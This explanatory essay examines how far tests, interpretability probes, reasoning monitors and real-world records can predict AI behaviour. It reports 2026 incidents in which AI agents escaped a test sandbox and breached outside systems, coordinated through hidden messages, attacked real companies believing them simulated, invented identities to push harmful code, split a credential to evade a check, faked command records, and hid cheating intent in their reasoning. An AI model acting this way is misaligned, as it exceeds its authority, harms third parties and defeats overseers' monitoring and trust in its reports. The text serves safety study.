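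Anthropic described a more direct intervention in the system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 that same month. Its researchers suppressed internal activity patterns that they associated with recognising a test, and in some settings the model then misbehaved more often. The February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, saw no blatant misalignment in preliminary tests. But the model remarked on being tested so often that Apollo did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

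A model that recognises a test may behave worse than it otherwise would, not only better. AISI's researchers suspected that GPT-6 Astra carried out some of its attacks because it took the situation for a simulation, where nobody would be harmed. Testers can't correct a result for this effect unless they know whether it made the model's behaviour look better or worse. More realistic tests can reduce the problem, as OpenAI's simulated conversations did.

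### Evidence from inside the system

F. W. J. Schelling thought that a bee's work would no longer seem accidental if we could see the animal's inner workings. Developers can at least inspect every number in an AI model, and they have records of how they trained it. This gives forecasters a third source of evidence, in addition to reasoning about how a certain kind of agent would act and observing how a particular system behaves. *Explaining AI through Mechanistic Interpretability* argues that this source is the most important for untried situations, because we can anticipate a system's response to something new only if we understand how the system is organised. In the toy case above, inspecting the stored numbers distinguishes network A from network B, which no test could do.

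Real models contain billions of numbers, so researchers look for patterns. One simple tool is the linear probe, which takes a weighted sum of a network's activations (the values it computes while processing an input). Researchers choose the weights so that the sum is high for examples of, for instance, deception and low for honest answers. Nicholas Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research tested such probes on a version of Meta's Llama in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes* (2025). The probes separated honest from deceptive answers with an AUC between 0.96 and 0.999. At a threshold that flagged 1 per cent of ordinary chat responses, they caught 95 to 99 per cent of deceptive responses.

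Even a probe this accurate would produce mostly false alarms if deception were rare. Suppose that one response in 10,000 is deceptive. Among a million responses, the probe would catch about 97 of the 100 deceptive ones but also flag about 10,000 innocent ones, so fewer than one alarm in 100 would be genuine. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues judged the performance insufficient as a robust defence.

Internal evidence has also helped people find an aim they did not know about. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Samuel Marks and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment at Anthropic in which researchers trained a model to exploit known errors in how other models grade answers. Four teams who did not know this then investigated the model. The three teams that could examine its internal workings and training data discovered the objective, and the fourth, which could only send it messages,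 did not. The successful teams used the training data and clever questioning as well as internal analysis, so the result supports giving investigators wider access more than it supports any one technique. They also knew there was probably something to find.

Written reasoning is much easier to read than activations. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior* (2025), Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI used one model to monitor another for cheating on programming tasks. The monitor caught 95 per cent of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60 per cent when it saw only the actions. This evidence is fragile, however. After the researchers penalised reasoning that revealed an intention to cheat, the model continued to cheat but no longer revealed it in its reasoning.

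The reasoning also doesn't always include what influenced the answer. Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by slipping hints into test questions and looking at the cases where a hint changed the answer. In those cases, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39 per cent. Reasoning that mentions a bad intention is therefore good evidence of one, but innocent reasoning is weaker evidence that the model has none. These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better or worse.

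*Aligning AI Through Internal Understanding* (2025), which favours this kind of research, lists three difficulties: the methods are hard to apply to large models, nobody is sure how far to trust the results, and a network's internal categories may not match human concepts. Underdetermination also remains, because researchers train a probe for deception on the examples they have and must then assume that it will respond to other kinds. But internal and behavioural evidence fail for different reasons, so passing every test and showing no sign of deception under a good probe leaves fewer alternatives open than passing the tests alone.

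### Claims that behaviour cannot verify

Governments have begun to ask for assurances about what AI systems are like, not only about what they do in tests. In *Behavioural Assurance Cannot Verify the Safety Claims Governance Now Demands*, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compared these requests with the evidence outside evaluators can obtain. They surveyed 21 laws, guidelines and other frameworks, including the European Union's AI Act and California's law on frontier AI. On their reading, many of the frameworks presume evidence that a system has no hidden objectives, will not slip out of human control and could not contribute to a catastrophe. Evaluators mostly have access only to a system's behaviour. Seth and Sankarapu call the difference between the evidence presumed and the evidence available the "audit gap".

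Their central argument is that a model that hides an objective during tests leaves the same record as a model that never had one. They consider behavioural tests sufficient for showing that a capability is present and for measuring bias or robustness, but insufficient for showing that deception or a hidden objective is absent. This logic is hard to fault, but their account of what the laws require is more open to dispute, because it depends on judgements about what each text implies, and they checked only four of the 21 against the original wording.

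To narrow the gap, they propose that developers let independent checkers repeat three kinds of internal test: a probe for the relevant behaviour, an experiment that disables the parts of the network thought to produce it, and a comparison of the model before and after safety training. The checkers would set the pass marks in advance and publish the results whatever they were.

Seth and Sankarapu think the strongest objection to this plan is that it might replace one fragile kind of assurance with another that only looks more scientific. They answer that three independent kinds of evidence are harder to fake than one, and that if the trial fails, governments should ask developers for more modest claims. But the trial accepts only claims that a checker can decide with a set of new test cases, such as the claim that a model refuses to help make biological weapons. The claim that a model has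 no hidden objective cannot be decided this way, so the trial could succeed completely without testing the claims that prompted it.

The best reply to the paper as a whole is that a regulator may not need to know what a model wants. Researchers in "AI control" design a system's surroundings to limit the harm it can do even if its aims are bad. The shop's payment system does this for single large transfers, whether or not the agent secretly wants to give away money. Seth and Sankarapu respond that control is a different question, and that laws often concern the model itself. If they are right about the laws, that is as much a reason to reword them as to look inside the models.

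Control also assumes, without proof, that the system cannot get around the barrier. Failed attempts to break through are only weak evidence of that, as GPT-6.2 Astra's success against AISI's Zero Energy network showed. Still, it is easier to test whether an agent can defeat a payment system than whether it secretly wants to, because testers can order it to try, and a success would prove that it can.

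## How AI systems have behaved in use, compared with what was expected

OpenAI learned in July 2026 that its agents had escaped the environment meant to contain them during a security test, though nobody had told them to. They also broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The agents were working on test tasks throughout, so this was not strictly deployment, but the systems they broke into were real. Some of the most informative records of AI conduct in 2026 come from tests that, like this one, affected systems outside the test.

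### Isolated agents that found each other

The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a known weakness in a program into a working attack. According to its technical report on the incident, OpenAI meant to contain the agents by running each in a separate environment with no direct internet connection and letting them fetch extra software only from an internal store. It had turned off the safeguards that normally block attacks, to measure the models' full ability, and relied instead on the isolation to limit what the agents could reach.

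The guarantee was false. Agents found previously unknown flaws in the software store and used the store to reach the internet. Between 11 and 13 July they ran their own code on 41 components of the server system that handles Hugging Face's datasets, obtained credentials and some internal data, and downloaded four private collections of code. Hugging Face announced a break-in on 16 July. OpenAI did not connect the break-in with its own agents until 20 July, after an alert about something else the agents had done.

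Nobody seems to have had any expectation about whether the agents would cooperate. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had discovered how to leave messages for each other in the software store. The three investigators came from METR, which evaluates AI systems, and Redwood Research, and worked at OpenAI's offices. By their count, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week, and about 700 joined the attack. Some risked failing their own tasks by running experiments to gather information for the others. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating came from training in which agents did better by working together through an approved tool.

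About 20 per cent of the agents on the message board were working on the attack before one of them showed that it could read files from Hugging Face's servers. The share then rose quickly to more than 90 per cent. Tests of one agent at a time could not have revealed this. The shop might run fifty copies of its refund agent that share a page of notes about difficult customers. In tests, each copy works alone and breaks the payment rule once in 10,000 cases. In use, the first copy to find a way round the rule may write it down, and the other 49 will read it. The rate from the tests then no longer applies, because the copies are not independent.

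The incident does not give a rate either, because Wijk and colleagues report only that OpenAI launched "tens of thousands" of agents. The share that used the message board would be 6 per cent of 20,000 agents but only 1.5 per cent of 80,000. An unreleased research model accounted for about 95 per cent of the agents involved and GPT-5.6 Sol for the rest. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes the two models as comparable in scale. Whether the research model was far more inclined to misbehave depends on how many agents of each kind OpenAI had started.

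### Warnings in the record

OpenAI already had records of conduct that pointed towards the attack. On 8 May, an agent that could not open some files it needed tried to reach the internet through the software store. It failed, but others succeeded later that month, partly by using notes that agents had left in the store. An internal team saw some of this. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert, which staff traced to ExploitGym. They advised that the test did not need to be stopped. After the agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July, OpenAI took it offline, fixed the faults it had found and resumed testing on 7 July. The next day, agents were again leaving each other messages.

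Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several warning signs and did not act on them. OpenAI accepts that, with hindsight, some could have prompted an earlier response. Anyone who combined the May and June records could have made a rough forecast that more agents would try to get out and that some would succeed. But such records help with prediction only if the people making the decision have read them, and according to OpenAI, the leaders responsible for responding to incidents did not realise how significant the messages were.

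OpenAI nevertheless calls the attack an outlier that needed a rare combination of circumstances: impossible tasks, models that kept trying for a long time, and messages from other agents that drew them away from their goal. The impossible tasks clearly mattered. OpenAI's 898 ExploitGym tasks include 198 that no model has ever solved. These made up 22 per cent of all the tasks but 93 per cent of those the agents discussed on the board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

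The combination may have been rare, but customers ask for impossible things every day, and developers want persistent models because they get more done. OpenAI also found that training had rewarded agents for probing their surroundings in ways the company had not intended, and that the agents did this more often as one training run went on. Such training gives some reason to expect similar conduct elsewhere.

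After the incident, OpenAI built a new test and found that the instructions and software it supplies with its products could make attacks on outside systems more than 100 times rarer. This is a good reason not to assume that customers' agents will behave as the test agents did. However, OpenAI describes these experiments as preliminary, and it designed them already knowing what kind of failure to look for.

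### What the agents were trying to do

In early accounts of the attack, the agents had a simple aim. Fortune (2026) reported in July that they had been looking in Hugging Face's datasets for answers that would let them pass the test. A Hugging Face employee who helped reconstruct the break-in told the magazine that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved rather cautiously. OpenAI's technical report also describes agents that tried to cheat by finding solutions online.

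Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' written reasoning, reached a different conclusion. Within hours of setting up the message board, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct answer to any of their tasks. They did not submit these answers because they believed the scoring program would read their records and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way. They seem to have attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scoring worked. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had no such check, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they already had.

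Both explanations fit the break-in, but they suggest different ways to prevent another. Keeping the answers off the internet would have removed the agents' reason to attack if they broke in to get the answers, but it would not have helped if they were trying to understand the scoring program. In either case, the agents gained access to other people's computers only as a means to a passing score, which is roughly what Omohundro's argument about subgoals predicts.

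The investigators acknowledge weaknesses in their evidence. They had six days on site and about 1,300 transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read them, although that model had taken part in the attack. It made mistakes that they did not notice for some time, and they can't rule out that it misled them deliberately. They could not question the research model because OpenAI had cut off access to it. Unlike the defendants in Quetelet's court records, the agents wrote the transcripts themselves, and in about 7 per cent of them they had made it look as if they had run one command when they had run another.

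The inquiry also left out the questions that matter most for prediction. According to The Decoder, METR thinks a full investigation should establish whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances, whether particular training runs reinforced the behaviour, and whether the developer's fixes address the causes. METR acknowledges this could take weeks or months. The developer may have moved on to another model by then.

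### A real network that models took for a simulation

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found six in which a Claude model had broken into a real organisation's systems. The six runs affected three organisations. In each test, the model's task was to break into an imaginary company's computers and retrieve a hidden piece of text. Anthropic had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, and its staff believed this. But the machines were online because of a misunderstanding with Irregular, which provided the test environments.

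What Anthropic expected was that nobody outside could suffer, whatever the models did. That reasoning was valid but rested on a false premise about a network, much like the engineer's confidence that the refund agent could not pay out more than 500 euros. Anthropic does not report any forecast of how a model would behave if it met a real system while believing that everything around it was invented. Three models did so, and each behaved differently:

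- Claude Opus 4.7 could not reach its imaginary target but found a real company with the same name. It took credentials and gained access to several hundred rows of the company's data. In all four runs, it eventually recognised that the company was real, and it carried on.
- Claude Mythos 5 published a harmful software package in a public library that programmers use. Fifteen real systems installed and ran it in about an hour, and the model used credentials from one of them to get further into a security company's systems. It had reasoned early on that this would be wrong on the real internet, then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026.
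- An unreleased research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application. It stopped when it worked out that the company had nothing to do with the exercise.

Mythos 5 mistook real systems for part of a test, whereas the usual worry is that a model will recognise a test. A model that behaves well whenever it believes the stakes are real may still do harm if it wrongly believes they are not.

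Anthropic points out that only the newest of the three models stopped, which would fit a pattern of more advanced models responding better, but says it would need more tests to be confident. The caution is justified because each model faced a different exercise. The research model had evidence that its target lay outside the exercise. Nobody knows what Opus 4.7 would have done with the same evidence, or what the research model would have done with a real company whose name matched the one in its instructions.

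Six runs in 141,006 is about 4 in 100,000. Four of the six came from the exercise with the matching name, so the rate depends at least as much on how often the test designers made that kind of mistake as on the models. Anthropic could calculate it only because it had kept every transcript and later reviewed them. The earliest incidents took place in April, and the two organisations Anthropic was able to reach had noticed nothing when it contacted them in July, so the lack of complaints over those roughly three months was not evidence that the models had done no harm.

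### Testing on the live internet

In a test that same July, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) deliberately gave its agents internet access. It wanted to know what a model could achieve with the resources of a human attacker, and it had turned off the developers' safeguards against misuse. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the agents needed the internet to download tools. The institute did not anticipate that the agents would use it to act against real people. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models and, by its own account, was too slow to revisit that judgement.

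The institute ran a cybersecurity exercise 122 times with seven models. In 10 of the runs, it found a total of 19 actions against real people or organisations that went beyond the task:

| Model | Runs | Runs with such actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious case, an agent tried to add harmful code to a public software project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to accept the code. When someone questioned the proposal in public, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. The maintainer refused to accept the code. AISI has found no evidence of actual harm, but notes that in several cases only people's vigilance prevented it.

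This design has some of the advantages of both an ordinary test and deployment. The institute chose the task and counted every run, so it can report that Mythos 5 went beyond its task in 9 of 43 runs (21 per cent). The agents also met real websites and people, whose responses a simulation would not have reproduced exactly. But those people had not agreed to take part in an experiment, and making such a test more realistic also increases the harm it can do.

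The 21 per cent figure is also less reliable than it looks, because the nine runs were not independent. One agent left public messages offering to work with others on the same exercise, later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind, and most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the exercise without going beyond its task, but in others it went beyond its task despite having everything it needed to solve the exercise properly. AISI says that it cannot yet tell how likely such conduct is in other conditions or outside tests.

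It did learn that the conduct was possible, which earlier tests had not shown. Evaluators can then look for such conduct more safely, as the institute later did in its simulated tests of GPT-6 Astra.

### Limited use under supervision

A developer can also let a few of its own staff use a model before anyone else does. OpenAI did this with a model designed to work on one problem for a very long time. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the model did things the company's usual tests had not captured. When it ran into a restriction, it often kept looking for a way round it, whereas earlier models had generally stopped and returned to the user.

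In one case, staff asked the model to improve the training of a small language model and told it to post the results only in the company's internal chat. The task came from a public contest whose instructions were to post results on a public website. The model followed the contest's instructions, spending an hour finding a gap in the restrictions on its internet access and then publishing its work. The damage was slight, and several other contestants used the method in record-breaking entries. In another case, an automatic check stopped the model from using a credential to look up other systems' solutions. The model split the credential into two pieces that the check did not recognise, then rejoined them. The refund agent's split payments would get round the shop's limit in the same way.

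OpenAI suspended access to the model. It turned the failures into new tests, trained the model to remember its instructions for longer, and added a monitor that checks a series of actions together and can pause the work. When OpenAI replayed some of the earlier situations, the new safeguards caught considerably more of the misconduct, and it judged that the misconduct they missed was of low severity. It restored limited access and reported several weeks later that it had seen no serious attempt to bypass the safeguards since.

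OpenAI concludes, correctly, that no fixed set of tests can anticipate every behaviour, but these failures may still have been predictable. A tester who knew that developers were training the model to persist might have asked what it would do when it met a restriction. The developer had made no prediction that the model's behaviour could contradict, and its tests were written for models that gave up sooner.

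OpenAI published this account on 20 July, the same day it found evidence that its agents might have attacked Hugging Face. Staff had been watching the long-running model as it worked and stopped it in time to prevent serious harm. But OpenAI says it had monitored models' reasoning mainly in internal coding work and less in research tests. It now says that its current monitoring system would have alerted staff to the Hugging Face agents more than a day before the break-in.

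### A forecast that nobody can check

In September 2026, OpenAI dropped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, because in internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within the limits of what it was authorised to do, according to *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, 2026).

OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra implies a forecast that the model would have exceeded its authority in public use too. That forecast cannot be tested, because the decision prevented the public use that would have tested it. If OpenAI releases a later version, its conduct will be evidence about a different model. OpenAI could simulate the deployment of GPT-6.1 Astra, but this would only produce a more detailed forecast, with no actual outcome to compare it with.

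This makes it harder to judge safety tests in general. Suppose that developers test 100 models, shelve the 10 that do badly and release the other 90, of which 5 then cause serious trouble. The tests were right about 85 of the 90 models that passed. Nobody knows how many of the 10 shelved models would have caused serious trouble, so the tests' overall accuracy could be anything from 85 to 95 per cent. A bank has the same problem when it refuses people loans, since it never finds out whether they would have repaid them.

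Some banks check whether their lending criteria are too strict by lending to a few applicants they would normally reject. A developer could similarly learn something about whether its tests were too strict by letting a few supervised users work with a model that has failed them. This would be hard to justify when the predicted failure is serious, although that is also when the developer would most want to know whether the prediction was right.

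### Counting ordinary conversations

Incident reports describe a few striking events but don't show how common they are. Measuring that requires a representative sample of everything a system does, including the millions of exchanges in which nothing goes wrong. Developers can take such a sample because they hold the records, although they usually have a model read them to protect users' privacy.

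For *Values in the Wild* (2025), Saffron Huang, Esin Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic took 700,000 conversations with Claude from one week and kept the roughly 308,000 that called for a value judgement. Another copy of Claude listed the values expressed in the replies. Anthropic had trained Claude to be helpful, honest and harmless, and most of the values it expressed fitted that description. Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28 per cent of these conversations and strongly resisted them in 3 per cent.

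The expectation was therefore broadly right, but the researchers found small groups of conversations in which Claude expressed values such as dominance and amorality. They thought most of these came from users who had tricked the model into ignoring its training. Anthropic suggested the method could help detect such tricks, but it needs real conversations, so it works only after release. It also shows only what Claude wrote, not what an agent would do with access to a payment system.

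In *Who's in Charge? Disempowerment Patterns in Real-World LLM Usage* (2026), Mrinank Sharma and colleagues searched 1.5 million conversations with Claude for harm that is hard to see in any one exchange. They looked for cases where the model might distort a user's beliefs or values, or lead the user to act against their own values. The most common kind of severe case, in which the model might distort the user's picture of reality, occurred in about one conversation in 1,300. At that rate, a service with 100 million conversations a week would have about 77,000 such cases, but a tester who tried 100 conversations would probably see none. The study measured the potential for harm, not actual harm, because a transcript seldom shows what the user did next.

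Even a complete count describes only the period it covers. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* (2026) reports that the longest 0.1 per cent of its coding agent's uninterrupted stretches of work grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 between October 2025 and January 2026. The increase was gradual and did not jump when Anthropic released a new model, which suggests that people had also begun to give the agent longer tasks as they came to trust it. A forecast based on the October records would have missed any such change in how people used the agent, even if it was right about the model.

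The shop has an easier job than Anthropic, because every refund appears in its accounts. At the end of each month, it can compare the actual rate of forbidden refunds with its forecast, without taking a sample or using another model to read the records. But it counts forbidden refunds only after it has paid them.
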